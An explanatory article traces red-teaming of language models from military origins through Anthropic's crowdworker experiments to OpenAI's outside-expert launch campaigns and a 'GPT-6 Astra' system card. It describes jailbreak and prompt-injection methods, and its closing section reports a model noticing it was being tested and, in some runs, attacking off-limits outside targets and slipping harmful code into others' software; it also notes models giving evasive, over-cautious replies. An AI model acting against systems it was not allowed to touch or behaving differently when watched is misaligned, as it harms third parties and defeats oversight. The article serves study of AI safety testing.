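# Red-teaming of language models: from safety research to routine launch step and purchased service

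## What red-teaming a language model means

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it on purpose to find harmful or unsafe behaviour before others do. A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a large body of text and writes replies to what a person types. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. The attackers may be people typing messages or programs sending thousands of them. They usually work for the developer or with its consent, and they report what they find so the developer can fix it. Until about 2023, red-teaming was mostly an exploratory method for safety and policy researchers. It has since become a regular step in product launches, and companies sell it as a service. The term "red-teaming" is much older than language models, and the people who use it still disagree about what it covers.

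### A harmless example

Suppose a public library runs a chatbot that recommends detective novels, and the library wants it never to reveal who did it. The chatbot is the *target model*, the model under attack. A tester sends it messages meant to draw out the ending, and each try is one attack attempt. A *safeguard* is any measure the library uses to prevent spoilers, such as training that teaches the model to refuse, a filter that blocks bad replies, or monitoring that flags an account that keeps asking. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets the model to do something its training should make it refuse. In *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a book review on a web page, and the model follows them against the wishes of the reader or the library.

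The *grader*, which can be a person, a rule or another model, decides which attempts worked. A rule that counts every reply containing the murderer's name as a success would be fast, but it would flag a harmless list of suspects and miss a reply that identifies the murderer only as "the doctor". A person would judge better but take much longer. The *attack success rate* is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, so 14 spoilers in 200 attempts give 7%.

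That figure is easy to misread because it depends partly on the grader. A stricter grader that also counts broad hints might find 22 spoilers in the same 200 replies, raising the rate to 11% with no change in the chatbot. Repeated attempts also make a spoiler more likely. If every attempt has an independent 7% chance, a reader who tries ten times has a chance of 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%, of spoiling the book. The rate also depends on which safeguards were running. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests testing an unguarded version of a model alongside the guarded one to compare them.

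### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the US military's formal use of the phrase to at least the 1960s, when the red team modelled Soviet behaviour.

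The military kept a broad definition of red teaming. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted as red teams groups that play the enemy, devil's advocates who criticise a plan, and advisers who offer a judgement from outside the usual channels. The board grouped them together because an organisation had set them up to challenge its own plans and assumptions, whether the target was a strategy paper or a submarine.

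Computer security adopted the practice of playing the enemy. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency pioneered red teams in the 1980s to test classified systems by simulating attackers. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, still defines a *red team* along those lines, as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack".

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how developers could back up their claims about safety, Brundage and colleagues advised organisations building AI to run red-team exercises and share their methods and tools. They noted that few developers had expertise in threat modelling, which means working out who would attack a system and how. They also proposed a professional community across companies, partly so that smaller firms could share the cost of a good team.

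They defined a red-team exercise as a structured effort to find flaws "in a plan, organization, or technical system". The 2023 US executive order on AI used nearly the same wording for AI red-teaming, but limited it to flaws in an AI system. Majumdar and colleagues object to this narrowing. They argue that a red team should already be at work when someone first proposes a product, asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and that testing a finished model comes too late for that question.

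### Two early experiments

Researchers at Facebook had meanwhile begun attacking language systems, though they used their own names for the practice. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, started with a classifier, a program that sorts messages into offensive and safe. They had in mind cases like Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down after users attacked it. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, earned a point in a game for each message that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. After every 1,000 such messages, the researchers retrained the classifier and had the workers attack it again, for three rounds in all.

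Workers wrote differently when they had a classifier to beat. In samples of 100 messages, 13% of those written without a classifier to beat contained profanity, while those that had fooled the classifier contained none and used more negation and figurative language. Retraining raised the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of offensive messages caught with the share of flagged messages that are offensive. On test messages from all three rounds, the final classifier scored 67.6 out of 100, compared with 41.8 for one trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages. However, the score on Wikipedia comments fell from 83.3 to 78.0. Each retrained classifier also scored zero on the next round's messages, because workers could submit only messages it had missed, but they did find another 1,000 every time.

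The target in that experiment was a filter. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers attack the chatbot itself. A worker held a conversation of 14 turns, tried to goad the bot into an unsafe reply, and marked each reply as safe or unsafe; three other workers then checked the labels. The resulting Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset holds 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and a third of those came from the bots, which makes roughly 10,000 failures. The study had a target model, attacks, graders and a repair step, in which the team trained a new safety classifier on the data. Feffer and colleagues point out that later researchers used the dataset to train automatic graders, which can recognise only the kinds of offence that it contains. Anthropic's larger study of 2022 also relied on crowdworkers.

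### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

A benchmark puts the same fixed questions to every model so that people can compare the scores. Red-teaming is an open search in which the tester changes course after each reply. *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, by staff at the chip company NVIDIA, explains why the difference matters. A single failure is enough to show that the failure is possible, and repeatability matters little during the search. A developer can also train a model on public benchmark questions, so a perfect score does not show that the model is secure, although a low score does reveal weaknesses. The distinction blurs once a tester has found an attack, because the developer can store it and rerun it on every new version as a *regression test*, and a large enough collection of these tests is effectively a benchmark.

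In a penetration test, specialists try to gain unauthorized access to a computer system. Someone attacking a chatbot can often just type a message into the same box that customers use, and the attack succeeds if the chatbot gives a reply it should not. The flaws also differ in how easily they can be fixed. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, observe that a small code change often closes an ordinary security hole, whereas many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. They add that computer security also has a few unfixable flaws, so the difference is one of degree.

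*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* defines auditing as assessing whether an organisation's behaviour is consistent with principles, regulations or norms. An auditor can therefore conclude that the organisation complies. A red team can prove that a weakness exists but, as CSET stresses, it cannot prove that there are none. CSET adds that people often take the promise of red-teaming as a guarantee anyway. Earlier work cited by Feffer and colleagues also warns that treating red-teaming as an audit could reduce how much information people share about possible vulnerabilities. An auditor may still examine how well a developer carried out its red-teaming.

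### No single agreed meaning

In its 2023 brief *What is Red Teaming?*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, acknowledged "a lack of clarity" about the term. It defined red teaming as a structured process for probing AI systems and products for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. That definition is broad enough to cover very different kinds of work, as the brief's case studies show. Microsoft's lawyers, engineers and policy staff probed a chatbot by hand. OpenAI recruited outside experts. Google DeepMind used an *attacker model*, a language model that writes attacks on the target model, and Anthropic asked biosecurity specialists whether its model could help someone cause biological harm.

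*Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) bases its definition of red-teaming on interviews with 28 people who had been attacking language models in late 2022 and early 2023. They had no shared name for what they did. Six called it prompt engineering and four called it red-teaming; others offered "alchemy" and "scrying". The paper's definition has five parts: the activity tests limits, has no malicious aim, is done by hand, depends on a team effort and calls for an "alchemist mindset", a readiness to try things without knowing why they work.

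Under that definition, DeepMind's automated attacks would not count as red-teaming. But the requirement of manual work deserves some caution, because Inie and colleagues knew of automated attacks and chose to study the human side. They also recruited participants from online jailbreaking circles at a time when formal red teams for language models barely existed.

NVIDIA, where Derczynski works, reports the five-part definition but itself defines red-teaming as systematic testing of models, and of systems containing them, for vulnerabilities and behaviours that pose risks. This definition does not require a human attacker. The company splits the work into security red-teaming, which looks for risks such as data theft, and content-based red-teaming, which looks for replies a model should not give. Security engineers need to judge the security findings, and ethics or legal staff the content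 findings.

People who do red-teaming describe the same split. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), people at outsourcing firms described simulating hackers to find flaws in systems, while other participants described preventing harmful content, and one likened the job to content moderation. CSET notes that purposes vary with the tester. A company with a consumer product may worry most about *content harm*, meaning harm from what a model says or depicts, such as hate speech or self-harm advice. On online platforms, this is handled by *trust and safety*, the department that writes and enforces the rules against abuse. Governments tend to care more about *national-security red-teaming*, which tests whether a model could help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. These tests measure *uplift*, which is how much the model improves a person's ability to do the harmful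 task compared with other available help.

People in the field disagree about whether AI and security red-teaming should become one discipline. Sinha and colleagues want to merge them because real attackers target the weakest link, whether that is a model or ordinary software. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on security red-teaming, in which no security paper recorded an attack on an AI component and no AI paper reported the planning and scanning stages that are standard for security teams. Opponents reply that AI differs in kind from other software, and that security practices would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. The case for merging looks strong for a product that connects a model to databases and web services. It is weaker for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to a distressed teenager, because the software has worked as designed. For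 harms of that sort, Sinha and colleagues themselves tell security teams to consult psychologists or virologists.

Feffer and colleagues compared six public cases and a large body of research, and found disagreement over the purpose of red-teaming, what to test, the setting and what to do with the results. Readers therefore learn very little from a developer's statement that it has red-teamed its model. They would also need to know who attacked which version, for how long, with which safeguards switched on, and who graded the replies.

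### What routine use would look like

Red-teaming done as a research experiment can end with a paper, but as a routine step it has to finish before launch, and a bad result can delay the launch. An effort with a set scope, aimed at one model, system or risk area, is called a *campaign*. NVIDIA says that it postpones a release when a model falls short. Microsoft told the Frontier Model Forum that it ran weekly rounds on Bing Chat during development, with more than 50 specialists taking part and passing results to the staff who measured and reduced the risks. Results would then go into a *system card*, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and known risks.

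Routine red-teaming also requires dedicated staff. NVIDIA has two skilled teams, one for language models and one for AI more widely. It also maintains garak, a free tool that runs stored attacks against almost any model and covers more than 120 categories of weakness. A developer may also use an *external assessor*, an outside organisation that tests its models or reviews its safety work. All of this costs money every year, so red-teaming needs a budget that continues after each launch.

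The Defense Science Board judged the Pentagon's use of red teams "mixed at best" and warned that a team could be "captured" by the bureaucracy, or end up so far from decisions that nobody listened. Its example of lasting success was a US Navy programme that had looked for weaknesses in the country's missile submarines since the early 1970s. That programme had stable funding and access to the details of what it was testing. It also answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme's chain of command who could order corrections.

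## Red-teaming as a research experiment, 2021–2023

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published the fullest record of an early red-teaming experiment. Between November 2021 and June 2022, it paid 324 people in the United States to try to make a chatbot misbehave. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, the results and the researchers' own doubts. The experiment tested whether larger models are easier or harder to attack, and whether this depends on how the developer has tried to make them safe.

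### How the experiment worked

Anthropic built four types of model, each in sizes of 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The plain model received one example conversation, enough to make it answer like an assistant, and served as the control. The prompted model received 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The third type used *rejection sampling*, in which the prompted model wrote 16 candidate replies, a second model scored them for harmfulness, and the worker saw only the two rated least harmful. Anthropic trained the fourth type with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which teaches a model to write replies that another model predicts people will prefer.

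Anthropic assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which one they had. It asked them to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", but never defined "harmful". It gave a few example topics and left the rest to them. Before each attack (a whole conversation), the worker wrote a short description of the plan. At every turn the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. Most conversations lasted one to four turns, and at the end the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

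Showing workers two replies doubled their chances of catching a bad one, so their average success rate of about 35% is probably higher than it would have been in an ordinary chat with one reply at a time.

### The people who did the attacking

Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, supplied 307 of the workers, who earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations. The other 17 came from the freelancing site Upwork and earned $20 an hour. Paying per set of conversations rewards speed, and some workers reused a single request as a template and swapped out words, which produced many attacks but little information.

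About 80% of the attacks came from roughly 50 people, or some 620 conversations each, so a few skilled attackers could have distorted the comparison between models. The researchers reran their analysis controlling for each worker's skill, the harmfulness of the stated plan and the platform, and the main results held. But statistical adjustment can't add the attacks that other people would have thought of. About two-thirds of the workers who answered a demographic survey had a college degree, twice the share in the US population.

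Anthropic also worried that the work might harm the workers. The researchers interviewed trust-and-safety professionals who had dealt with the same problem at large technology companies, and took much of their advice. The researchers gave workers specific warnings about the content, told them to avoid any topic they found too upsetting, and encouraged breaks. A separate group, which reviewed finished conversations, could preview and skip transcripts, and shared a chat channel with the research staff. In 49 survey responses from 15 reviewers, the average score for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4.

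That is reassuring about the reviewers, who all came from Upwork. The professionals had also advised paying workers for their time, because quotas add to the stress of dealing with harmful material. Anthropic paid the reviewers this way but continued to pay the attackers on Mechanical Turk by the set.

### Did larger models resist better?

Rejection sampling was the hardest type to attack by the workers' own ratings, and the prompted model was no harder than the plain one. The second result surprised the researchers, because the 14 examples had reduced toxic replies in earlier tests with fixed questions, especially in the largest models. They suspected that fixed questions were a milder test than a person actively trying to attack the model.

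The paper's best-known finding is that larger RLHF models were harder to attack, while the other types showed no trend with size. The evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests. The workers' ratings show no clear trend with size for any type. The trend appears only in a harmlessness score that a preference model assigned to the replies, and Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that RLHF had trained the models to raise that score. Anthropic also matched each RLHF model with a preference model of the same size, so the 52-billion-parameter chatbot was trained with a larger preference model. Greater size may still have helped, but this experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the larger preference model.

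Later studies disagree about whether larger or more capable models resist attacks better. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings. More capable attackers did better, and success fell sharply once the target outscored the attacker on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Four early Llama models from Meta resisted better than their scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues take as a sign that heavy safety training can make up for weaker abilities. By contrast, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found only a limited link between a model's resistance and its size or capability in a public competition where almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models.

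The disagreement may come from the kind of attack. The competition's targets were agents, models that act through tools such as email or a shop's ordering system, and many attackers used prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads. Hidden instructions succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct messages. A model could plausibly get better at recognising harmful requests without getting better at ignoring instructions hidden in a document.

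### How the attacks became training data

Each time a worker picked the more harmful of two replies, Anthropic gained a labelled pair. An earlier companion paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), describes how Anthropic used these pairs. The researchers combined about 44,000 of them with 96,000 from conversations in which workers asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. They then trained a *preference model* on the combined set, which scores replies to predict which one people would favour.

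This model ranked the 16 candidates in rejection sampling and supplied the reward in RLHF. Testing therefore fed into training from the beginning. The choices workers made when attacking the prompted model shaped the safeguards that the next workers faced. The need for training data also explains why 17,739 of the study's 38,961 attacks targeted the largest prompted model.

A model can score well on a harmful request just by refusing, which is easy to learn. Bai and colleagues found that, at one stage, many of their models answered any sign of unhappiness by recommending therapy. They blamed the way they had collected the red-team data. Workers always picked the worse reply, and the conversation continued from there. After the first turn, the models therefore had no examples of a good answer to a harmful request, such as one that explains the problem and tries to talk the person out of it.

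Having workers pick the worse reply helps find faults, but it is a poor way to teach a model how to behave. Bai and colleagues partly corrected the problem by training on more requests for help, and advised others to have workers choose the better reply. The problem also affects how to interpret the success of rejection sampling, because Ganguli and colleagues thought those models were often harmless only because they were evasive. When models are scored by attack success rate, an evasive reply counts in the model's favor even if the person asking is frightened.

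### What made it research

Anthropic paid people to attack a plain 2.7-billion-parameter model because it needed a control for its question about model size. A company checking only whether a product was ready would have had no reason to test a model it would never sell. Anthropic then released the results for free. The workers alone had cost at least $60,000, and the researchers estimated that staff and computing raised the total at least tenfold.

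They published their reasons against release: someone could use the attacks to train a harmful model, the conversations might expose weaknesses in deployed systems, and critics could pick out the nastiest examples to embarrass the company. After consulting academics and people at three companies that were deploying language models, they released all the attacks except conversations that a filter had flagged for possible personal details. Other groups later worked with the data. *IterAlign* (2024), a method for aligning models, used it alongside two sets of harmful questions, and *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) drew on the transcripts and their harmlessness scores.

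The paper also describes what the campaign missed. No worker asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on computer code. In informal tests, Anthropic's own staff found that the RLHF model would misbehave when asked to play a villain, an attack that does not appear in the published data. When workers asked for instructions for making weapons or drugs, the researchers were unsure whether they knew enough to judge the answers. They suggested bringing in specialist organisations, much as OpenAI had used domain experts on its image generator DALL-E 2 and would again on GPT-4.

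Researchers had the most trouble deciding whether an attack had worked. For a sample of 1,000 attacks, Anthropic had three reviewers read each conversation and rate it on the scale the attacker had used. Agreement between the reviewers and the original attacker was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker's rating raised it to 0.55.

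Ganguli and colleagues' list of questions for the whole field included "What constitutes a successful red team attempt?" as well as who should do the attacking, how to protect the attackers, what to tell them and how to analyse the results. They asked for a neutral forum where developers could work out common practices, because most organisations have strong reasons to keep findings to themselves. Nearly two years later, in *Challenges in red teaming AI systems*, Anthropic still complained of a lack of standardized practices. According to Fortune's *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (2024), the same post rated crowdsourced attacks as offering far more breadth than depth.

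### Working out what counts as harm

Anthropic had let its workers decide what counted as harm. Researchers who automated the attacks needed a definition that a program could apply, and many used an existing one. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, for example, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) paired an attacker model with a classifier that detected offensive replies. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) objected that red-teaming adds little when a developer already has a classifier for bad replies, because the developer could simply use it as a filter.

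This objection goes a bit too far. Rejection sampling is effectively a filter of that kind, and Anthropic's workers still got harmful replies past it, but people rather than a classifier were judging those replies. The objection does hold for an automated search that relies on the same classifier as the filter, because it can find only failures that the filter would have caught anyway.

Casper and colleagues proposed red-teaming in three steps. The red team first *explores* by collecting a varied sample of what the model produces in its intended use. It then *establishes* what counts as failure by having people label the sample and training a classifier on their labels. Finally, it *exploits* the model's weaknesses with an attacker model that earns rewards for variety and for triggering failures that the classifier detects. In a trial on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, 31% of replies to the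 attacker were toxic, up from under 1% without an attack. When the researchers removed the reward for variety, the attacker repeated a couple of words endlessly and drew no toxic replies.

In their main experiment, they looked for false statements from GPT-3, a larger OpenAI model. They had planned to label statements as true or false by common knowledge, but many were opinions, or too vague or obscure to judge, so they added a third label, "neither". Two people labelled each of 20,000 statements. When the two people's labels were combined, 60% of the statements were labelled true, 22% false and 18% neither. The labels record what people believe, so the claim that camels store water in their humps counted as true.

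As a control, the researchers ran the same attack with a classifier trained on an existing set of true and false claims. The attacker soon drew replies from GPT-3 that this classifier marked as false 95% of the time, but most were toxic or violent and made no claim. With the new classifier, the attacker steered GPT-3 towards US politics and drew out text that resembled political misinformation.

The comparison is good evidence that a borrowed definition can misdirect a search, but weaker evidence that the new one worked. In a check on held-out examples, the classifier recognised only 44% of obviously false statements. The main measure of success relied on the same classifier, which marked 74% of the replies under attack as false, but the attacker had been trained to elicit replies that the classifier would mark as false. Anthropic's finding about model size has the same flaw.

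Most researchers have continued to borrow their definitions of harm. In *What Counts as Attack Success*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that five developed their own definition and 23 gave none. They then applied eight common automatic graders to the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models under one automated attack. The paper's first author judged 4.2% of the older model's replies and 5.0% of the newer one's to be successful attacks, too small a difference to matter. With one grader, the rates were 4.4% and 1.9%, which would make the newer model look safer, although the gap could be chance. With OpenAI's moderation tool, they were 3.5% and 7.7%. The tool flagged 34 of the newer model's replies that the first author had not counted, but 32 of those were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons.

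## The pre-launch campaign with outside experts

Anthropic's 2022 experiment relied on crowdworkers, and its researchers were unsure whether they could judge a model's answers about weapons or drugs. OpenAI built its launch campaigns around specialists who could judge such answers. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a campaign in four steps. OpenAI chooses the risks and the testers, decides which version of the model they will attack, gives them access and instructions, and turns their reports into risk assessments and tests. The paper is OpenAI's account of its own practice, so it is better evidence of how the company plans campaigns than of how well they work.

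### Choosing the risks and the testers

OpenAI's staff set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results and know which new abilities to expect. They also consider past trouble with the company's content rules and likely uses of the product. Ideally, each area of testing starts from the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" In medicine and law, for example, testers might check whether the model has become overconfident or invents citations. In cybersecurity, they might check whether it makes attacks faster, cheaper or possible for less skilled attackers.

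Developers choose testers to suit the risks they want to examine. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility that the model would act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, which generates images, it was more concerned with misinformation and bias. Ahmad and colleagues also want a group of testers to vary in language, country, age, gender and education. The testers may be individuals, academic groups or companies that sell red-teaming, and they can add to the list of risks after they start work.

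Even so, staff choose whom to invite based on their first guesses about the risks. If nobody at the company has thought of a risk, the testers may not include an expert on it. Anthropic's crowdworkers left a similar gap when none of them asked for malicious code.

Good testers are also getting harder to find. Ahmad and colleagues expect that, as models improve, people will need more knowledge to judge how dangerous an answer is. The best-qualified people often have research or business interests in the same field, and access to an unreleased model can give them an advantage over competitors.

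### What each kind of access can miss

After the main training on text, the developer puts a model through *post-training*, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The developer then adds filters and account monitoring before launch. Ahmad and colleagues describe four kinds of access for outside experts, which depend on how much of this work is finished.

Testers may get an early version with no safeguards, which can reveal dangerous abilities while there is still time to change the training. But a model without post-training is harder to use and less helpful, so testers may underestimate what the finished model can do. They also learn nothing about how safe the product will be. The developer may have to prepare this version specially.

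Testers given a partly protected version of the model can check its refusals and any abilities that post-training has added. Their findings can still influence the filters, but they can't attack the filters because this version doesn't include them.

A version with both trained refusals and working filters is much closer to the product, but it may still lack the enforcement that protects a live service. Suppose a tester needs 200 suspicious requests to find a jailbreak, but the live service would suspend the account after 20. The jailbreak is real, but the test exaggerates how easily a customer could find it.

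Only the launched product has everything in place, including enforcement and connections to outside tools. But by then the public is using it, and a tester may discover a harm only after it has happened to someone.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, more than 20 Microsoft specialists first attacked GPT-4 with none of the company's own safeguards in place. Later rounds on Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, started from the list of risks the specialists had compiled and still turned up new ones. Microsoft concluded that it needed to test both the underlying model and the product built on it.

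### What testers receive and hand back

The instructions usually describe the model, its existing safeguards, the priority risks and how to record results. OpenAI often lets testers explore freely when it is looking for unfamiliar risks. To check a known threat, it may specify the topic, the kind of attacker to imagine and the report format.

The interface also affects what testers find. An API, which lets one program send requests to another, allows them to run many attacks automatically. The ordinary app shows them what customers will see. OpenAI has also used feedback platforms that display several replies to the same message side by side, much as Anthropic showed its workers two replies at a time. Testers can explore more freely in a chat window, while a data-labelling tool takes them through set tasks and produces more orderly data.

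Testers typically submit their message, the model's reply, a risk category, a severity rating and an explanation of the rating. The explanation is worth the extra work because Anthropic's reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Ahmad and colleagues expect record-keeping to become harder as conversations grow longer and models use speech or other software.

Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental-health support, fair pay and informed consent for red-teamers, who have to think like attackers and read harmful material. They also call for tight control over the reports, since an attacker could use a record of a working jailbreak.

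### Turning reports into decisions

OpenAI's staff compare each reported example with the company's rules. If a rule covers it, they decide whether the model's reply broke that rule. If no rule applies, they can write a new one or change the behaviour they want from the model. A campaign can therefore change the company's definition of harm as well as find violations of it. Testers and staff sometimes disagree about what is acceptable, and the company decides.

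OpenAI uses some examples as a starting point for repeatable automated tests and others as ideas for new research. For example, testers found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as ordinary characters. OpenAI then tested whether the model could encrypt or compress a message that another model could read.

None of the four steps includes a rule for stopping a launch. Ahmad and colleagues partly recognise this gap, concluding that red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and a way to hold someone accountable for the risks testers find. Without a threshold, a company can run a careful campaign, publish an honest summary and still launch the product whatever the testers found.

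### Why bring in outsiders?

Ahmad and colleagues give four purposes for outside red-teaming: finding new risks, stress-testing safeguards, adding specialist knowledge and providing an independent assessment. They give an example for each except the last.

Testers found that GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered. DALL-E testers got around the safeguards against sexual images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of things that look like the forbidden content, and OpenAI strengthened those safeguards before launch. Scientists tested how well the o1 models, which reason at length before responding, could write biology lab protocols and answer lab safety questions.

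Outside experts can supply expertise that OpenAI lacks, and their involvement plausibly reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest, which makes the results easier to trust. But OpenAI chooses the testers, pays them, selects the version they see and decides what to do with their findings. This leaves them poorly placed to tell the public that the company has made a bad decision.

### How the format became standard

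OpenAI made preliminary risk assessments for GPT-3 and for Codex, a model that writes computer code. It began using outside red teams for major launches with DALL-E 2 in 2022. According to a press article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers that February, before the release. The article also reports that when OpenAI tried to filter out some unwanted images, the model produced fewer images of women in general. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told the reporter that much of the work at that point was being open with users about the remaining limitations.

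The GPT-4 campaign was larger and covered more fields. OpenAI began recruiting in August 2022, about seven months before it released the model, and 41 researchers and industry professionals took part, according to the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI chose the fields based partly on problems with earlier models and partly on what users seemed increasingly interested in doing. Over several rounds, the experts tested early versions of the model and then versions with unfinished safeguards. OpenAI reported reducing many of the risks they identified, but said that some remained and that the exercise did not cover every risk.

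OpenAI announced a standing Red Teaming Network on 19 September 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI seeks diverse group of domain experts* (2023). In its open call, *Red Teaming Network* (2023), the company said that its efforts had grown from internal testing to work with outside experts. It accepted applications until 1 December. The network gave OpenAI a list of people it could call on for later campaigns, so it did not have to recruit a new group for every launch.

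AI Singapore's *OpenAI Red Teaming Network* (2024), a repost of the announcement, explains that members were not guaranteed work, because OpenAI would choose people for each project and look for new perspectives in later campaigns. OpenAI would pay members for their time and welcomed people who could spare as little as five hours a year. That makes it easier for a practising doctor or lawyer to take part, but five hours is very little time to learn how a model behaves and attack it thoroughly.

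OpenAI wanted its red teaming network to include members from many countries and from fields such as psychology, education, linguistics and biology. Maginative's *OpenAI Invites Domain Experts to Join New Red Teaming Network* reports that members had to sign non-disclosure agreements. The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI's account of what they found.

OpenAI described outside expert red-teaming in the introduction to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), two weeks after announcing the network. The open-ended part of that campaign revealed weaknesses involving misleading images, sexual content and images of self-harm. OpenAI also reported on red-teaming in its system cards for GPT-4, the image-reading version of GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1, so by the end of 2024 readers could expect such an account with each major launch.

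GPT-4o required a different kind of campaign because people could talk to it. In the model's system card, OpenAI describes a fourth phase in which testers used the voice feature in OpenAI's iPhone app, as customers would. They held real-time conversations using audio and video input, and reviewed and labelled the conversations in an internal tool. They could freely explore the model's abilities, but also had to look for new risks and attack the safeguards as OpenAI developed them.

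After testing showed that GPT-4o could imitate a user's voice, OpenAI built safeguards and tests to detect any departure from the assistant's approved voices. The testers had many different voices and accents, so OpenAI also used their recordings to check whether the model performed and refused requests consistently for different speakers, which it could not have done with typed messages from crowdworkers.

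### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model the company classified as Critical for cybersecurity, its label for the most dangerous abilities. Specialist organisations did most of the outside testing described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), work that individual experts had done for GPT-4. The table compares the card's sections on Astra with the Frontier Model Forum's brief on GPT-4.

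| | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 41 people | Number of people undisclosed |
| Time spent testing | No figure in the brief | Three days for Apollo Research; other totals undisclosed |
| Outside organisations named | None in the brief | Apollo Research, Gray Swan, Irregular, SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute; four private red-teaming organisations unnamed |
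| Risk areas for outside testers | Fairness, alignment, trust and safety, disinformation, chemistry, biology, nuclear risks, cybersecurity, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education, healthcare | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception and sabotage, unauthorised cyberattacks, how well people can monitor the model, biological and cyber abilities |
| Results published | Summary in the system card | Scores, summaries and selected examples; full attack records unpublished |

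The outside work on Astra was more specialised and covered narrower subjects. The GPT-4 campaign had a visible place for professions such as law and teaching, which is hard to find in the published account of Astra. OpenAI also tested Astra for self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content and safety for teenagers, but names no outside organisation for those areas. It used simulated users to test long conversations about mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI may have consulted experts whom it doesn't mention, and one model cannot establish an industry-wide trend.

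Earlier in the process, OpenAI also held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to work out which biological threats future models might create and how to test for them.

#### How much the outside results can show

The four unnamed organisations looked for jailbreaks, using both people and automated methods. They had *grey-box* access, meaning that they could see part of how the system worked, in this case which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. OpenAI counted a jailbreak only if it got the model to do things that the company's policies should block and left it able to do them well.

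The outside organisations found no jailbreak that met those criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyberattacks, and the company says it has added safeguards against them. Its internal testers had a considerable advantage because they could read the model's reasoning and the private safeguard policies. OpenAI does not say whether their jailbreaks would have met the criteria it applied to the outside testers, so the two results are hard to compare.

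The outside testers' results are even harder to interpret without knowing how much work they did. Finding nothing after 20 hours is much weaker evidence than finding nothing after 2,000. OpenAI estimates that part of its automated testing used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on one A100 chip, or about 23 years. That estimate includes the computing used by Astra but not by the attacker models. There is no comparable figure for the time people spent testing.

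Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra and could read its reasoning for only two of them. References to being tested appeared in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about whether the model was safe.

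Even limited outside testing can catch something that the developer's tests miss. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra could have cheated on extremely difficult hacking tasks by attacking nearby systems that were off limits, but it never tried. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a different test in which earlier attempts at a hacking task had failed and the model appeared to have internet access. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, including trying to slip harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

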